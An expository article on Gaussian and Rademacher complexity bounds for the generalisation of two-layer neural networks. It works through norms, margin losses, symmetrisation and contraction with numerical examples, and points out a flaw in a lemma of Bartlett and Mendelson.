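# Gaussian complexity bounds on the generalisation of two-layer neural networks, and how well they match trained networks

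## Two-layer networks, the generalisation gap and the size of the weights

A machine-learning model that fits its training examples may still do badly on new ones. Statistical learning theory studies this risk, often by proving generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Many of these bounds depend on the richness of the class of functions the model can represent. One measure of this richness is Gaussian complexity, which is based on how well functions in the class can match random noise.

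Neural networks are a hard case for this kind of theory because they often have far more weights than training examples. By classical reasoning they should memorise those examples, yet many predict well on new ones. Networks with a single hidden layer are the simplest that show this puzzle. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, chose to study them because these networks responded to increasing size in the same way as a much deeper image classifier.

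### The network, its margin and its losses

A two-layer network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = Σ_j v_j φ(w_j·x), with j running from 1 to m.

Each of the m hidden units computes a weighted sum of the entries of the input x, using its own weight vector w_j, and applies an activation function φ to the result. The output weight v_j sets how much that unit contributes to the network's output. The vectors w_j are the rows of an m-by-d matrix W, and m is the width of the network. The most common activation is the ReLU, φ(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear activation, the network would be a linear function of x.

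For example, suppose a network with two inputs and three hidden units has hidden weights w_1 = (3, 4), w_2 = (1, 0) and w_3 = (0, 2), and output weights v = (1, −2, 0.5). For the input (1, 1), the hidden units receive 7, 1 and 2, and the output is 7 − 2 + 1 = 6. For (1, −1), they receive −1, 1 and −2. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, and the output is −2.

In a two-class problem, the label y is +1 or −1 and the sign of f(x) is the prediction. The margin is y f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right, and large when f(x) is also far from zero. If both inputs above have the label +1, their margins are 6 and −2. With more classes, the network has one output per class, and the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

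The error rate counts 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one. That count jumps at margin zero, which is awkward for proofs that need functions to change gradually. The ramp loss puts a slope in place of the jump. For a chosen γ > 0 it equals

- 1 if the margin is 0 or less,
- 1 − margin/γ if the margin lies between 0 and γ,
- 0 if the margin is γ or more.

With γ = 10, the two inputs have ramp losses of 0.4 and 1. The ramp loss is never below the zero-or-one count, so an upper bound on its expected value also bounds the error rate. A larger γ makes the slope gentler, which shrinks the complexity term in a bound, but it also increases the number of correctly classified training examples that count as partial errors. Doubling every output weight doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so a margin is informative only relative to the size of the weights.

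The training loss L_S(f) is the average loss over the n training examples. The population loss L(f) is the expected loss on a new example from the same source, and the generalisation gap is L(f) − L_S(f). Experimenters cannot compute L(f) exactly, so they estimate it on held-out test data.

Training usually means gradient descent, which starts from random weights W0 and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step. The training loss generally differs from the loss in the bound, because the zero-or-one count is flat almost everywhere and gives no direction to move in. For instance, Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, train with cross-entropy,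 a smooth loss that penalises low confidence in the correct label, but evaluate their bounds with the ramp loss at γ = 1.

### Measuring the weights

A norm measures the size of a vector or matrix as a single number. The norms below appear throughout the literature on two-layer networks, and each is shown with its value for the three-unit example.

| Norm | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
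| Euclidean norm | square root of the sum of squared entries of a vector | 5, 1 and 2 for the three w_j; 2.29 for v |
| 1-norm | sum of the absolute entries of a vector | 7, 1 and 2 for the three w_j; 3.5 for v |
| Frobenius norm of W | square root of the sum of squared entries of the matrix | √30 ≈ 5.48 |
| Spectral norm of W | largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector | √28 ≈ 5.29 |
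| Path norm | sum over hidden units of the absolute output weight times the Euclidean norm of w_j | 1·5 + 2·1 + 0.5·2 = 8 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | Frobenius norm of W times Euclidean norm of v | ≈ 12.5 |

The matrix WᵀW has rows (10, 12) and (12, 20), and its eigenvalues are 28 and 2. The spectral norm of W is the square root of the larger eigenvalue, √28 ≈ 5.29. This is the largest factor by which W stretches any input, and it applies to inputs along the direction (2, 3). Unlike the spectral norm, the Frobenius norm accounts for the stretch in every direction, because its square is the sum of both eigenvalues, 30.

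Lei and Xie use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the path norm never exceeds the product of the Frobenius norms. The path norm can be far smaller. For example, if every output weight is 1/√m and only one hidden unit has non-zero incoming weights, the product is √m times the path norm.

For ReLU networks, another advantage of the path norm is that it is unaffected by rescaling weights between the layers in ways that preserve the function. Because φ(ct) = cφ(t) for any positive c, multiplying w_1 by 10 and dividing v_1 by 10 leaves the function unchanged. In the example, this raises the product of Frobenius norms from 12.5 to about 103, while the path norm stays at 8. Rescaling each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal size lowers the product to 8 as well. The product therefore depends partly on how the weights are divided between the layers.

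### What a uniform convergence bound promises

If we fix a single network before seeing any data, its average loss on n independent examples will be close to its expected loss. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 13,007 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.011.

A trained network is a different matter, because training picked it for its low loss on these very examples. The standard remedy is to ask for a limit that holds for every function in a class F at once. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

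L(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ε(n, δ) for every f in F.

This is a uniform convergence bound, meaning that the limit holds for every network in F, including whichever one training selects. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, define it in a two-sided form, which bounds the absolute value of the gap. The worst function in F therefore sets the limit, even if training never produces anything close to it.

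An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more carries no information and is called vacuous. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter standard, under which a bound is vacuous if the population loss it implies is no better than random guessing. With two equally common classes, guessing has an error rate of 0.5, so a bound of 0.7 is vacuous by this standard but not by that of Lei and Xie, who use 1 as their threshold.

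### Why counting parameters fails

If F contains only N functions, adding up the failure probabilities of N separate Hoeffding bounds gives a limit of √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2n)) on the generalisation gap. A computer that stores each of p weights in 32 bits can represent at most 2^(32p) networks, which makes the limit roughly √(11p/n). The largest network in Lei and Xie's experiments has 2^18 hidden units and 1,024 inputs, so it has about 270 million weights, and it is trained on 13,007 images of handwritten digits. The limit for this network is about 480, but the gap cannot exceed 1.

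The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension gives a more refined count that also works for continuous weights. A class of functions shatters a set of points if, for every assignment of two labels to the points, some function in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) states the resulting limit on the gap, which is of order √(VC dimension/n). *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1988) applied this theory to networks of threshold units and derived a sample size that grows at least as fast as the number of weights.

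VC bounds are no better for ReLU networks. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the VC dimension of a network with p weights in L layers is at most of order pL log p, or p log p for two layers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the resulting bound on the generalisation gap scales as √(md/n), which is about 144 for Lei and Xie's largest network. The bound also grows with every hidden unit added, whereas Neyshabur and colleagues and others have found that wider networks can generalise better.

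Sharper proofs cannot fix this. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, constructed a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d weights that can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs. They project the inputs onto a line where no two coincide and place one ReLU threshold just below each projected point. They then choose the output weights one at a time, from left to right. Each new unit is zero on all earlier points, so its weight can be chosen to fit its own point without changing the network's output on the earlier ones.

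If the labels are coin flips, some network in the class has zero training error but, like every other network, an error rate of one half on new data. A bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the class and the sample size must hold in this case too, so it cannot be below one half.

The same thing happens in actual training. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units and 1,209,866 parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With the true labels it reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 50.5% on the test set. With random labels it reached 99.3% and 10.6%, where chance is 10%. The gaps are about 49 and 89 percentage points, with the same architecture and number of examples. Even the network trained on true labels generalises poorly, but the parameter count is the same in both cases and so cannot explain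 the difference between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes classical parameter counting as often vacuous for modern deep networks.

### Bartlett's route through the size of the weights

VC theory uses only whether each prediction is right, but training produces more information than that. Networks of the 1990s typically learned by reducing the squared error against targets of −1 and +1, which pushes outputs away from zero as well as onto the correct side of it. If the average squared error is at most ε, then for any α between 0 and 1, at most a fraction ε/(1 − α)² of the training examples have a margin below α.

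Peter Bartlett's *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than...* replaced the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension. This is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way while keeping its output at least γ above or below a threshold at each point. A class of two-layer networks with unlimited width and bounded weights can have infinite VC dimension but a finite fat-shattering dimension at every γ. This is because networks with small weights can label arbitrarily many points in every way only if their outputs can be arbitrarily close to the threshold.

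The best-known statement is in the journal paper. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, considers two-layer networks of sigmoid units, whose S-shaped activation stays within fixed limits, and supposes that the absolute weights attached to each unit add up to at most A. Apart from logarithmic factors in A and n,

error rate on new data ≤ error estimate from the training set + A³ √(log d / n).

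The error estimate is essentially the share of training examples that the network fails to classify correctly by a clear margin. The width m does not appear.

The reason is a lemma by Bernard Maurey. The network's output is a weighted combination of hidden units, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most A. The lemma shows that an average of k well-chosen units, suitably scaled, comes within a squared distance of order A²/k of any such combination. The number of units needed to approximate the network therefore depends on A and the desired accuracy, not on how many units the network has. Bartlett also saw this as a justification for weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and for early stopping, which halts training before the weights grow large.

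The bound can be large even though it does not depend on width. If the three-unit example used sigmoids, A would be 7 and A³ would be 343. Even with d = 2, and with every constant and omitted logarithm set to 1, it would take about 80,000 examples to bring the second term below 1. The result also does not cover ReLU units, whose outputs are unbounded. Zhang and colleagues pointed this out and added that later extensions to other norms did not seem to explain their observations either. But later bounds kept the same form, in which one term depends on margins on the training set, the other depends on weight norms, and the number of units does not appear explicitly. That form left open which norm to use and how large that norm is in a network trained by gradient descent.

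### Three meanings of "tight"

Papers in this field call a bound tight in three senses, and much apparent disagreement comes from mixing them up.

A complexity bound is tight for a whole class of networks if someone has proved a lower bound of the same order, so that no better analysis of that class could improve the result by more than a constant or logarithmic factor. Lei and Xie prove a result of this type, as do Neyshabur and colleagues. These results apply to the class as a whole, but gradient descent may reliably produce networks that are much simpler than the class allows.

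Practitioners would care more about how close the bound is to the observed gap, for example a bound of 0.03 when the gap is 0.02. Gastpar and colleagues call such a bound "tight", and "uniformly tight" if it stays close for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They prove that no bound computed from the training set and the learned function alone can be uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting. When the sample size n is at most half the VC dimension, any such estimate of the population loss is off by about 1/8 or more in a large share of cases. A bound can still be close for one particular algorithm on one kind of data.

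In the remaining sense, a bound matches trained networks if it changes as the real gap does. Nagarajan and Kolter ask that a bound shrink with the number of examples at the same rate as the real gap, change with width as the real gap does, and rise as more training labels become random. A bound can do this and still be vacuous. If two networks have gaps of 0.02 and 0.01, a bound that gives 40 and 20 is proportional to the gaps but far above 1, while a bound that gives 0.6 and 0.7 is below 1 but ranks the networks the wrong way round. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a thesis, reports both problems in practice. It describes existing bounds as too loose for practical use and cites experiments by Jiang and colleagues in which many of the complexity measures behind them correlated negatively with generalisation.

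## How correlation with random noise limits the generalisation gap

A useful bound needs a measure of richness that responds to the size of the weights and to the actual training inputs. Noise provides one. Attach a random sign σ_i, equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half, to each training input x_i. The signs have nothing to do with the inputs, so a class can match them well only if it is flexible enough to match almost anything. The Rademacher complexity of a class F on the sample S is

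R_S(F) = E_σ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ_i σ_i f(x_i),

where E_σ is the average over all draws of the signs and "sup" (supremum) is the largest value that functions in the class can reach or approach. The Gaussian complexity G_S(F) has the same formula with independent standard Gaussian numbers g_i in place of the signs. Averaging over random samples as well gives R_n(F) and G_n(F).

A class with a single function has complexity zero, because the function's correlation with the noise averages to zero. At the other extreme, a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has Rademacher complexity 1, because some function always matches the random signs exactly. Its Gaussian complexity is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian.

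Bartlett and Mendelson multiply the sum by 2/n instead of 1/n and take its absolute value before the supremum. For a class that contains −f whenever it contains f, their complexity is exactly twice the one defined above. The formulas below all use 1/n and no absolute value, including those converted from papers with other conventions.

### From the worst gap to random signs

The proof works with losses between 0 and 1. Let z = (x, y) be a labelled example, h_f(z) the loss of f on it, and H the class of all these loss functions. The quantity to control is the worst gap in the class,

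Φ(S) = sup over f in F of [L(f) − L_S(f)].

The argument below follows Sutherland (2024), in *Rademacher Complexity*, a set of lecture notes.

The first step shows that Φ(S) stays near its mean. Replacing one training example changes each average loss by at most 1/n, so it changes Φ(S) by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any quantity that depends on n independent variables and changes by at most c_i when only the i-th variable changes. The probability that such a quantity exceeds its mean by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/Σc_i²). Here Σc_i² = 1/n, and therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

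Φ(S) ≤ E Φ(S) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The last term is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed network. Taking the supremum over an infinite class does not increase this bound on the fluctuations, so a richer class raises only the mean of the supremum.

To bound the mean, introduce a second sample S′ = (z′_1, …, z′_n), independent of the first and from the same source. Nobody has to collect this "ghost sample", which exists only in the proof. The population loss L(f) is the expected value of the average loss on S′. Choosing the worst f after seeing S′ allows more overfitting than choosing it beforehand, so

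E Φ(S) ≤ E sup over f of (1/n) Σ_i [h_f(z′_i) − h_f(z_i)].

The examples z_i and z′_i are independent and have the same distribution, so swapping them reverses the sign of the i-th term without changing the expectation. This holds for any set of swaps, and so also on average over random swaps. Each term can therefore be multiplied by a random sign σ_i, a step called symmetrisation.

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the expression splits into one part for S′ and one for S. The minus sign in the second part makes no difference, because −σ_i has the same distribution as σ_i. Each part equals R_n(H), and the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

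L(f) − L_S(f) ≤ 2 R_n(H) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

R_n(H) averages over samples the experimenter does not have. Applying McDiarmid's inequality a second time replaces it with R_S(H), which depends only on the observed sample, and changes the last term to 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With 13,007 examples and δ = 0.05, that term rises from about 0.011 to 0.036.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, checked this chain of steps in the proof assistant Lean 4. Their version bounds the gap in both directions. They also had to state a condition that textbooks usually leave implicit, because the supremum over an uncountable class may not be measurable, and its expected value is then undefined. Their theorem ensures measurability by requiring that the functions vary continuously with their parameters and that a countable set of parameters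 comes arbitrarily close to all the others. Two-layer ReLU networks with the ramp loss meet both requirements, since the loss is continuous in the weights and rational weights approximate all real ones.

Symmetrisation itself loosens the bound only slightly. *Learning with Stochastic Orders* (2022) adapts an argument from Martin Wainwright's textbook to bound the expected value of a distance between a distribution and a sample from it. This value is at most four times the Rademacher complexity of a class of functions, and at least half the complexity of the same class after subtracting each function's mean. Apart from the effect of subtracting means, symmetrisation therefore loosens the bound by only a constant factor. If such a bound is hundreds of times larger than a trained network's generalisation gap, most of the excess must come from taking the worst case over the class or from later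 steps that estimate the complexity.

For classifiers whose outputs are +1 or −1, the argument applies directly to the error rate. The loss is then (1 − y f(x))/2, and the factor of one half cancels the 2 in the bound. Bartlett and Mendelson obtain

error rate ≤ training error rate + R_n(F) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

They also show that the Gaussian complexity of such a class is at most of order √(D/n), where D is the VC dimension measured only on the sample. Bounds based on noise are therefore never much worse than VC bounds and can be much better when the data are easy. Their more general theorem allows any cost function that lies between the true loss and 1. The last term in its bound is √(8 ln(2/δ)/n), about 0.048 in the example above.

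### From signs to Gaussians, and back

A standard Gaussian g_i has the same distribution as σ_i|g_i|, a random sign times an independent random size. Fix the signs' distribution and regard the expected supremum as a function of the sizes. This function is convex, and Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Replacing every |g_i| by its mean, √(2/π), can therefore only lower the result:

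G_S(F) ≥ √(2/π) R_S(F), or R_S(F) ≤ √(π/2) G_S(F) ≈ 1.25 G_S(F).

*On the boundedness of Bernoulli processes* (Bednorz and Latała, 2013) gives this argument in one line. The constant cannot be improved, because the class of all sign patterns has Rademacher complexity exactly 1 and Gaussian complexity exactly √(2/π).

Any bound on the Gaussian complexity of the losses now yields a bound on the gap. Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, state it in the form

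L(f) ≤ L_S(f) + √(2π) G_S(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where √(2π) ≈ 2.51 is 2 times 1.25. They describe the two complexities as "nearly interchangeable" and differing only by a constant factor. That is correct in the direction they use, but the reverse can cost more.

Consider the class of all functions whose absolute values on the sample average at most 1. Their vectors of values (f(x_1), …, f(x_n)) fill a 1-norm ball of radius n. The function that correlates best with given noise equals n or −n on the example where the noise is largest in absolute value, and zero elsewhere. Random signs all have absolute value 1, so the Rademacher complexity is 1. With Gaussian noise, the complexity is the expected largest absolute value among n random draws, which grows like √(2 ln n) and is about 4.1 at n = 13,007.

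No class does worse than this by more than a constant factor. *Exercise 5.5* (2021), a worked solution to a problem in Wainwright's book, bounds each |g_i| by the largest of them and takes that factor outside, which gives

G_S(F) ≤ 2√(ln n) R_S(F).

Bartlett and Mendelson state a weaker factor of order ln n, which they credit to Nicole Tomczak-Jaegermann. Recent papers, including *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026), use the square root of ln n.

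Only functions that concentrate on a few examples can cause a large discrepancy. Bednorz and Latała proved this by settling a conjecture of Michel Talagrand that had been open for about 25 years. They showed that each function's values on the sample can be split into two parts. The first part has an average absolute value of at most a constant times R_S(F). The second parts, taken over all functions, form a class whose Gaussian complexity is at most a constant times R_S(F). The first parts can have a large Gaussian complexity only by concentrating on the few examples with the largest noise values, as in the 1-norm ball. In *A Bayesian Proof of the Bernoulli Theorem*, Liu and Zadik (2026) found a more direct proof that relates the sign complexity to the problem of estimating a signal under heavy-tailed noise. They note that an internal model at OpenAI independently produced another proof.

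Bartl and Mendelson (2025), in *Do we really need the Rademacher complexities?*, use "Gaussian" for a different quantity, which comes from the limiting process that shares the class's covariance structure rather than from Gaussian noise attached to the observed inputs. Their statement that Rademacher complexities can be considerably larger than their "limiting gaussian counterparts" therefore does not contradict the factor of 1.25. The difference matters for heavy-tailed data, where a finite sample can look very unlike the limit.

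### Passing through the loss and the activation

The bounds so far involve the complexity of the losses H, but the norms of the weights control the network's outputs. Contraction connects the two. A function φ has Lipschitz constant K if |φ(a) − φ(b)| ≤ K|a − b| for all a and b. Contraction says that applying φ to every function in a class multiplies its Rademacher complexity by at most K:

R_S(φ∘F) ≤ K R_S(F).

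The proof handles one training example at a time. Hold every sign except σ_1 fixed, and let A(f) be the sum of the terms for the other examples. Averaging over the two values of σ_1 gives half the supremum, over pairs f and f′, of

φ(f(x_1)) − φ(f′(x_1)) + A(f) + A(f′).

The difference of the first two terms is at most K|f(x_1) − f′(x_1)|. Swapping f and f′ leaves A(f) + A(f′) unchanged, so the supremum is the same without the absolute value. This gives the expression for a class in which multiplication by K replaces φ on the first example. Repeating the step for the other examples completes the proof.

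The contraction inequality is weaker when complexity is defined with absolute values. Hsu (2020), in *Rademacher process*, gives the constant as 2K in that case and requires φ(0) = 0. The condition is necessary. If the class contains only the zero function and φ is the constant 1, applying φ raises the complexity from zero to about √(2/(πn)), although the Lipschitz constant of φ is zero. Without absolute values, the complexity is zero both before and after applying φ.

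For Gaussian noise, contraction follows from a comparison between two families of Gaussian variables. The *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field* (2017) puts the two main comparison results in plain terms. Slepian's lemma says that if two families have equal variances, the one with larger distances between its members has a stochastically larger maximum, meaning that its maximum is more likely to exceed any given level. The Sudakov–Fernique inequality drops the condition on the variances and compares only the expected maxima. In symbols, for variables with mean zero,

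if E(X_s − X_t)² ≤ E(Y_s − Y_t)² for every s and t, then E sup X_t ≤ E sup Y_t.

To use it, set X_f = Σ g_i φ(f(x_i)) and Y_f = K Σ g_i f(x_i). The squared distance between X_f and X_f′ is Σ[φ(f(x_i)) − φ(f′(x_i))]². The Lipschitz condition makes this at most K² Σ[f(x_i) − f′(x_i)]², which is the squared distance between Y_f and Y_f′. Therefore

G_S(φ∘F) ≤ K G_S(F).

Chatterjee (2008), in *An error bound in the Sudakov-Fernique inequality*, proves the comparison in about a page. The proof replaces the maximum of N variables with the smooth function β⁻¹ ln Σ exp(βx_i), which exceeds it by at most β⁻¹ ln N. It then moves from X to Y through the mixture √(1 − t) X + √t Y, where X and Y are independent. The derivative of the expected smooth maximum is a weighted sum of the differences E(Y_i − Y_j)² − E(X_i − X_j)², with non-negative weights. The expected smooth maximum therefore cannot fall as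 t goes from 0 to 1, and as β grows, the smooth maximum converges to the ordinary one.

Bartlett and Mendelson used a version of the comparison with an extra factor of 2. For scalar contraction, they instead converted between Gaussian noise and random signs, which adds a factor of ln n that Sudakov–Fernique avoids. They used the comparison for functions with several outputs, such as the scores of a classifier with k classes. If φ has Lipschitz constant K in the Euclidean distance between output vectors, they bound the Gaussian complexity of the composed class by 2K times the sum of the complexities of the separate outputs. With constant 1 in the comparison, 2K becomes K. They also applied Gaussian comparison to a two-layer network with 1-norm limits on its weights.

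Contraction is where the margin enters. The slope of the ramp loss is never steeper than 1/γ, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ. The label y_i in the margin makes no difference to the complexity, because σ_i y_i is another random sign. The losses therefore have complexity at most R_S(F)/γ. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

error rate ≤ average ramp loss on the training set + (2/γ) R_n(F) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

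For a class closed under negation, Bartlett and Mendelson have 4/γ in place of 2/γ because their definition of complexity takes absolute values, which doubles the constant in the contraction inequality.

### The linear class

Linear functions are the simplest class for which the size of the weights controls the complexity. Take all functions f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. Their correlation with the signs is (1/n) w·(Σ σ_i x_i). For given signs, the best w points in the same direction as Σ σ_i x_i and has length B, which gives

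R_S(F) = (B/n) E‖Σ σ_i x_i‖.

The average of a non-negative quantity is at most the square root of the average of its square. Expanding the square gives terms σ_i σ_j x_i·x_j. For i ≠ j the two signs are independent and the term averages to zero, while for i = j the signs cancel and leave ‖x_i‖². So

R_S(F) ≤ (B/n) √(Σ‖x_i‖²) = B‖X‖_F/n,

where X is the n-by-d matrix whose rows are the inputs and ‖X‖_F is its Frobenius norm. The calculation uses only that the noise values are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The same bound therefore holds for G_S(F), as Bartlett and Mendelson point out.

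For the two inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) with B = 1, the Frobenius norm is 2 and the bound is 1. The four possible sums Σ σ_i x_i all have length 2, so the Rademacher complexity is also 1. The Gaussian complexity is √π/2 ≈ 0.89. In general, for random signs, the root mean square length is at most √2 times the average length by the Khintchine–Kahane inequality, so the bound B‖X‖_F/n is at most √2 times the Rademacher complexity of this class.

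If every input has length at most 1, the bound becomes B/√n, whatever the number of input dimensions. The margin bound then has a main term of 2B/(γ√n). With 13,007 examples, B = 10 and γ = 1, this is about 0.175. This term reaches 1, making the bound vacuous, when B/γ is about 57.

A limit on the 1-norm of w leads to a slightly different result. Sonoda and colleagues verified that if the absolute weights add up to at most B and no input entry exceeds c in size, then

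R_S(F) ≤ (cB/√n) √(2 ln(2d)).

Here the best w puts all its weight on one input coordinate, so the calculation involves a maximum over d coordinates with two possible signs each, which introduces the logarithm. For d = 1,024, the extra factor is about 3.9.

### Estimating the complexity by fitting noise

In principle, an experimenter can measure a class's complexity without a formula by drawing one set of random signs, treating them as labels, and finding the function in the class that correlates best with them. Bartlett and Mendelson used McDiarmid's inequality to show that a single draw is enough. If the functions take values between −1 and 1, the measured correlation differs from the complexity (defined with absolute values) by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−t²n/2). With n = 13,007 examples, the measurement is within about 0.024 of the complexity at least 95% of the time.

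If a classifier outputs +1 or −1, its correlation with random labels is 1 minus twice its error rate on them. A class of networks that can fit random labels, as the networks of Zhang and colleagues did, therefore has nearly maximal complexity unless a limit on the weights shrinks the class.

The function that correlates best with the noise can be hard to find. For the linear class it has a formula, but for a network with limited weights, finding it is a non-convex optimisation problem. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* notes that computing the Rademacher complexity is NP-hard for some classes, which means that no efficient method is known or expected. Gradient descent on the noise may stop at a correlation of 0.4 when another network in the class might reach 0.9. The theorem needs an upper bound on the highest correlation in the class, and training on noise gives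 only a lower estimate.

Bartlett and Mendelson also considered the maximum discrepancy, which needs no random signs. It is the largest difference, over all functions in the class, between a function's average on the first half of the sample and its average on the second half. For a class closed under negation, half its expected value is within 2√(2/n) of the Rademacher complexity, which is about 0.025 at n = 13,007. But computing the maximum discrepancy involves a similar search over the class. They concluded that the practical approach was to build bounds for complicated classes from bounds for simpler ones.

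### Norms measured after training

The margin bound requires the function class to be chosen before seeing the data, such as all linear functions with ‖w‖ ≤ B for B = 10. However, the final norm is not known until training ends. If training produces weights of norm 37.2, setting B = 37.2 afterwards is invalid, because the class would then depend on the sample that the theorem treats as random.

The solution is to prove the bound for each of B = 1, 2, 3, and so on, allowing the bound for B = k to fail with probability 6δ/(π²k²). These probabilities add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ all the bounds hold together. After training, the bound to use is the one for the measured norm rounded up to the next whole number.

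For a linear function with ‖w‖ = 37.2, k is 38. With 13,007 inputs of length at most 1, γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, rounding up raises the main term from 0.652 to 0.666, and the last term rises from 0.011 to 0.020. Together they add about 0.69 to the training loss, compared with 0.66 if B = 37.2 had been fixed in advance. Even at a norm of one million, the last term is only about 0.035, because it depends on k only through the square root of a logarithm. A grid of powers of 2 makes this term grow even more slowly, but rounding up can then nearly double the main term.

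The same method can handle several quantities at once, such as the norms of a two-layer network's hidden and output weights. Each norm gets its own grid, and the allowed failure probability is divided among all pairs of grid values. The method also lets γ be chosen after training. Bartlett and Mendelson did this in a bound for decision trees by applying the margin bound for every whole-number value of 1/γ and then picking the most favourable one. The grids add so little to the bound that its size depends almost entirely on the main term, which still grows in proportion to the measured norm.

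## The Gaussian complexity of a two-layer network with bounded weights

Linear functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B have Gaussian complexity at most B‖X‖_F/n. For two-layer ReLU networks, the corresponding bound is 2κ‖X‖_F/n, where κ is the largest path norm in the class. Adding a hidden layer of any width therefore introduces a factor of 2 and replaces B with κ. The argument goes back to Bartlett and Mendelson, who limited the 1-norm of the weights in both layers.

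### The output layer drops out

Bartlett and Mendelson's Theorem 18 covers networks f(x) = Σ_j v_j φ(w_j·x) in which the absolute output weights add up to at most 1 and the absolute weights into each hidden unit add up to at most B. The activation stays between −1 and 1, has Lipschitz constant K and satisfies φ(0) = 0, as the S-shaped function tanh does with K = 1. The theorem bounds the Gaussian complexity by

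(cKB √(ln d)/n) · max over k and l of √(Σ_i (x_ik − x_il)²),

where c is an unspecified constant and x_ik is the k-th entry of input x_i. The inputs matter only through the largest distance between two columns of the data matrix X. The width m does not appear.

To see why, fix the noise values g_i. The correlation of a network with the noise is a weighted sum over its hidden units:

Σ_i g_i f(x_i) = Σ_j v_j Z(w_j), where Z(w) = Σ_i g_i φ(w·x_i).

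Because the |v_j| add up to at most 1, this sum cannot exceed the largest |Z(w_j)|. A network can reach that value by giving its best unit an output weight of 1 or −1 and every other unit zero. The supremum over networks of any width is therefore a supremum over single units:

G_S(F) = (1/n) E sup over ‖w‖₁ ≤ B of |Z(w)|.

Bartlett and Mendelson prove more generally that adding all weighted averages of a class's functions to the class does not change its complexity. A network with a million hidden units therefore matches the noise no better than the best single unit, even though it can compute functions that no single unit can.

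The absolute value costs a factor of at most 2. Since Z(0) = 0, the suprema of Z and of −Z are both at least zero, so the supremum of |Z| is at most their sum. The two have the same expected value because −g has the same distribution as g. For an odd activation such as tanh, −Z(w) equals Z(−w), and the factor disappears. Contraction then removes the activation at the cost of its Lipschitz constant, which leaves

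G_S(F) ≤ (2K/n) E sup over ‖w‖₁ ≤ B of w·q, where q = Σ_i g_i x_i.

### The missing corners in Lemma 19

The remaining problem is linear, and Bartlett and Mendelson treat it in Lemma 19. A linear function on a 1-norm ball is largest at a corner. In two dimensions the ball of radius 1 is a diamond with corners (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and in d dimensions there are 2d corners. For q = (−3, 1), w·q is largest at (−1, 0), where it equals 3. The printed proof uses only the d positive corners, which would give 1 here, so it has the largest q_k where it should have the largest |q_k|.

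This mistake makes the lemma false as stated. With d = 1 there is only one column, so the largest distance between columns is zero and so is the bound. But if all n inputs equal 1, the functions wx with |w| ≤ 1 have Gaussian complexity exactly √(2/(πn)), or about 0.008 at n = 10,000. The printed bound is also zero in higher dimensions if all the columns of X are identical, and no choice of the constant c can fix it.

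The correct version needs a bound on the maximum of N Gaussian variables with mean zero and standard deviation at most s, which need not be independent. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

exp(λ E max Z_k) ≤ E exp(λ max Z_k) ≤ Σ_k E exp(λZ_k) ≤ N exp(λ²s²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E max Z_k ≤ (ln N)/λ + λs²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln N).

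Each entry q_k is Gaussian, and its standard deviation is the length of column k of X. The 2d corners correspond to the variables q_1, …, q_d and −q_1, …, −q_d, so N = 2d and

G_S(F) ≤ (2KB/n) √(2 ln(2d)) · max over k of √(Σ_i x_ik²).

The factor √(2 ln(2d)) is the same as in the random-sign bound that Sonoda and colleagues verified for linear functions.

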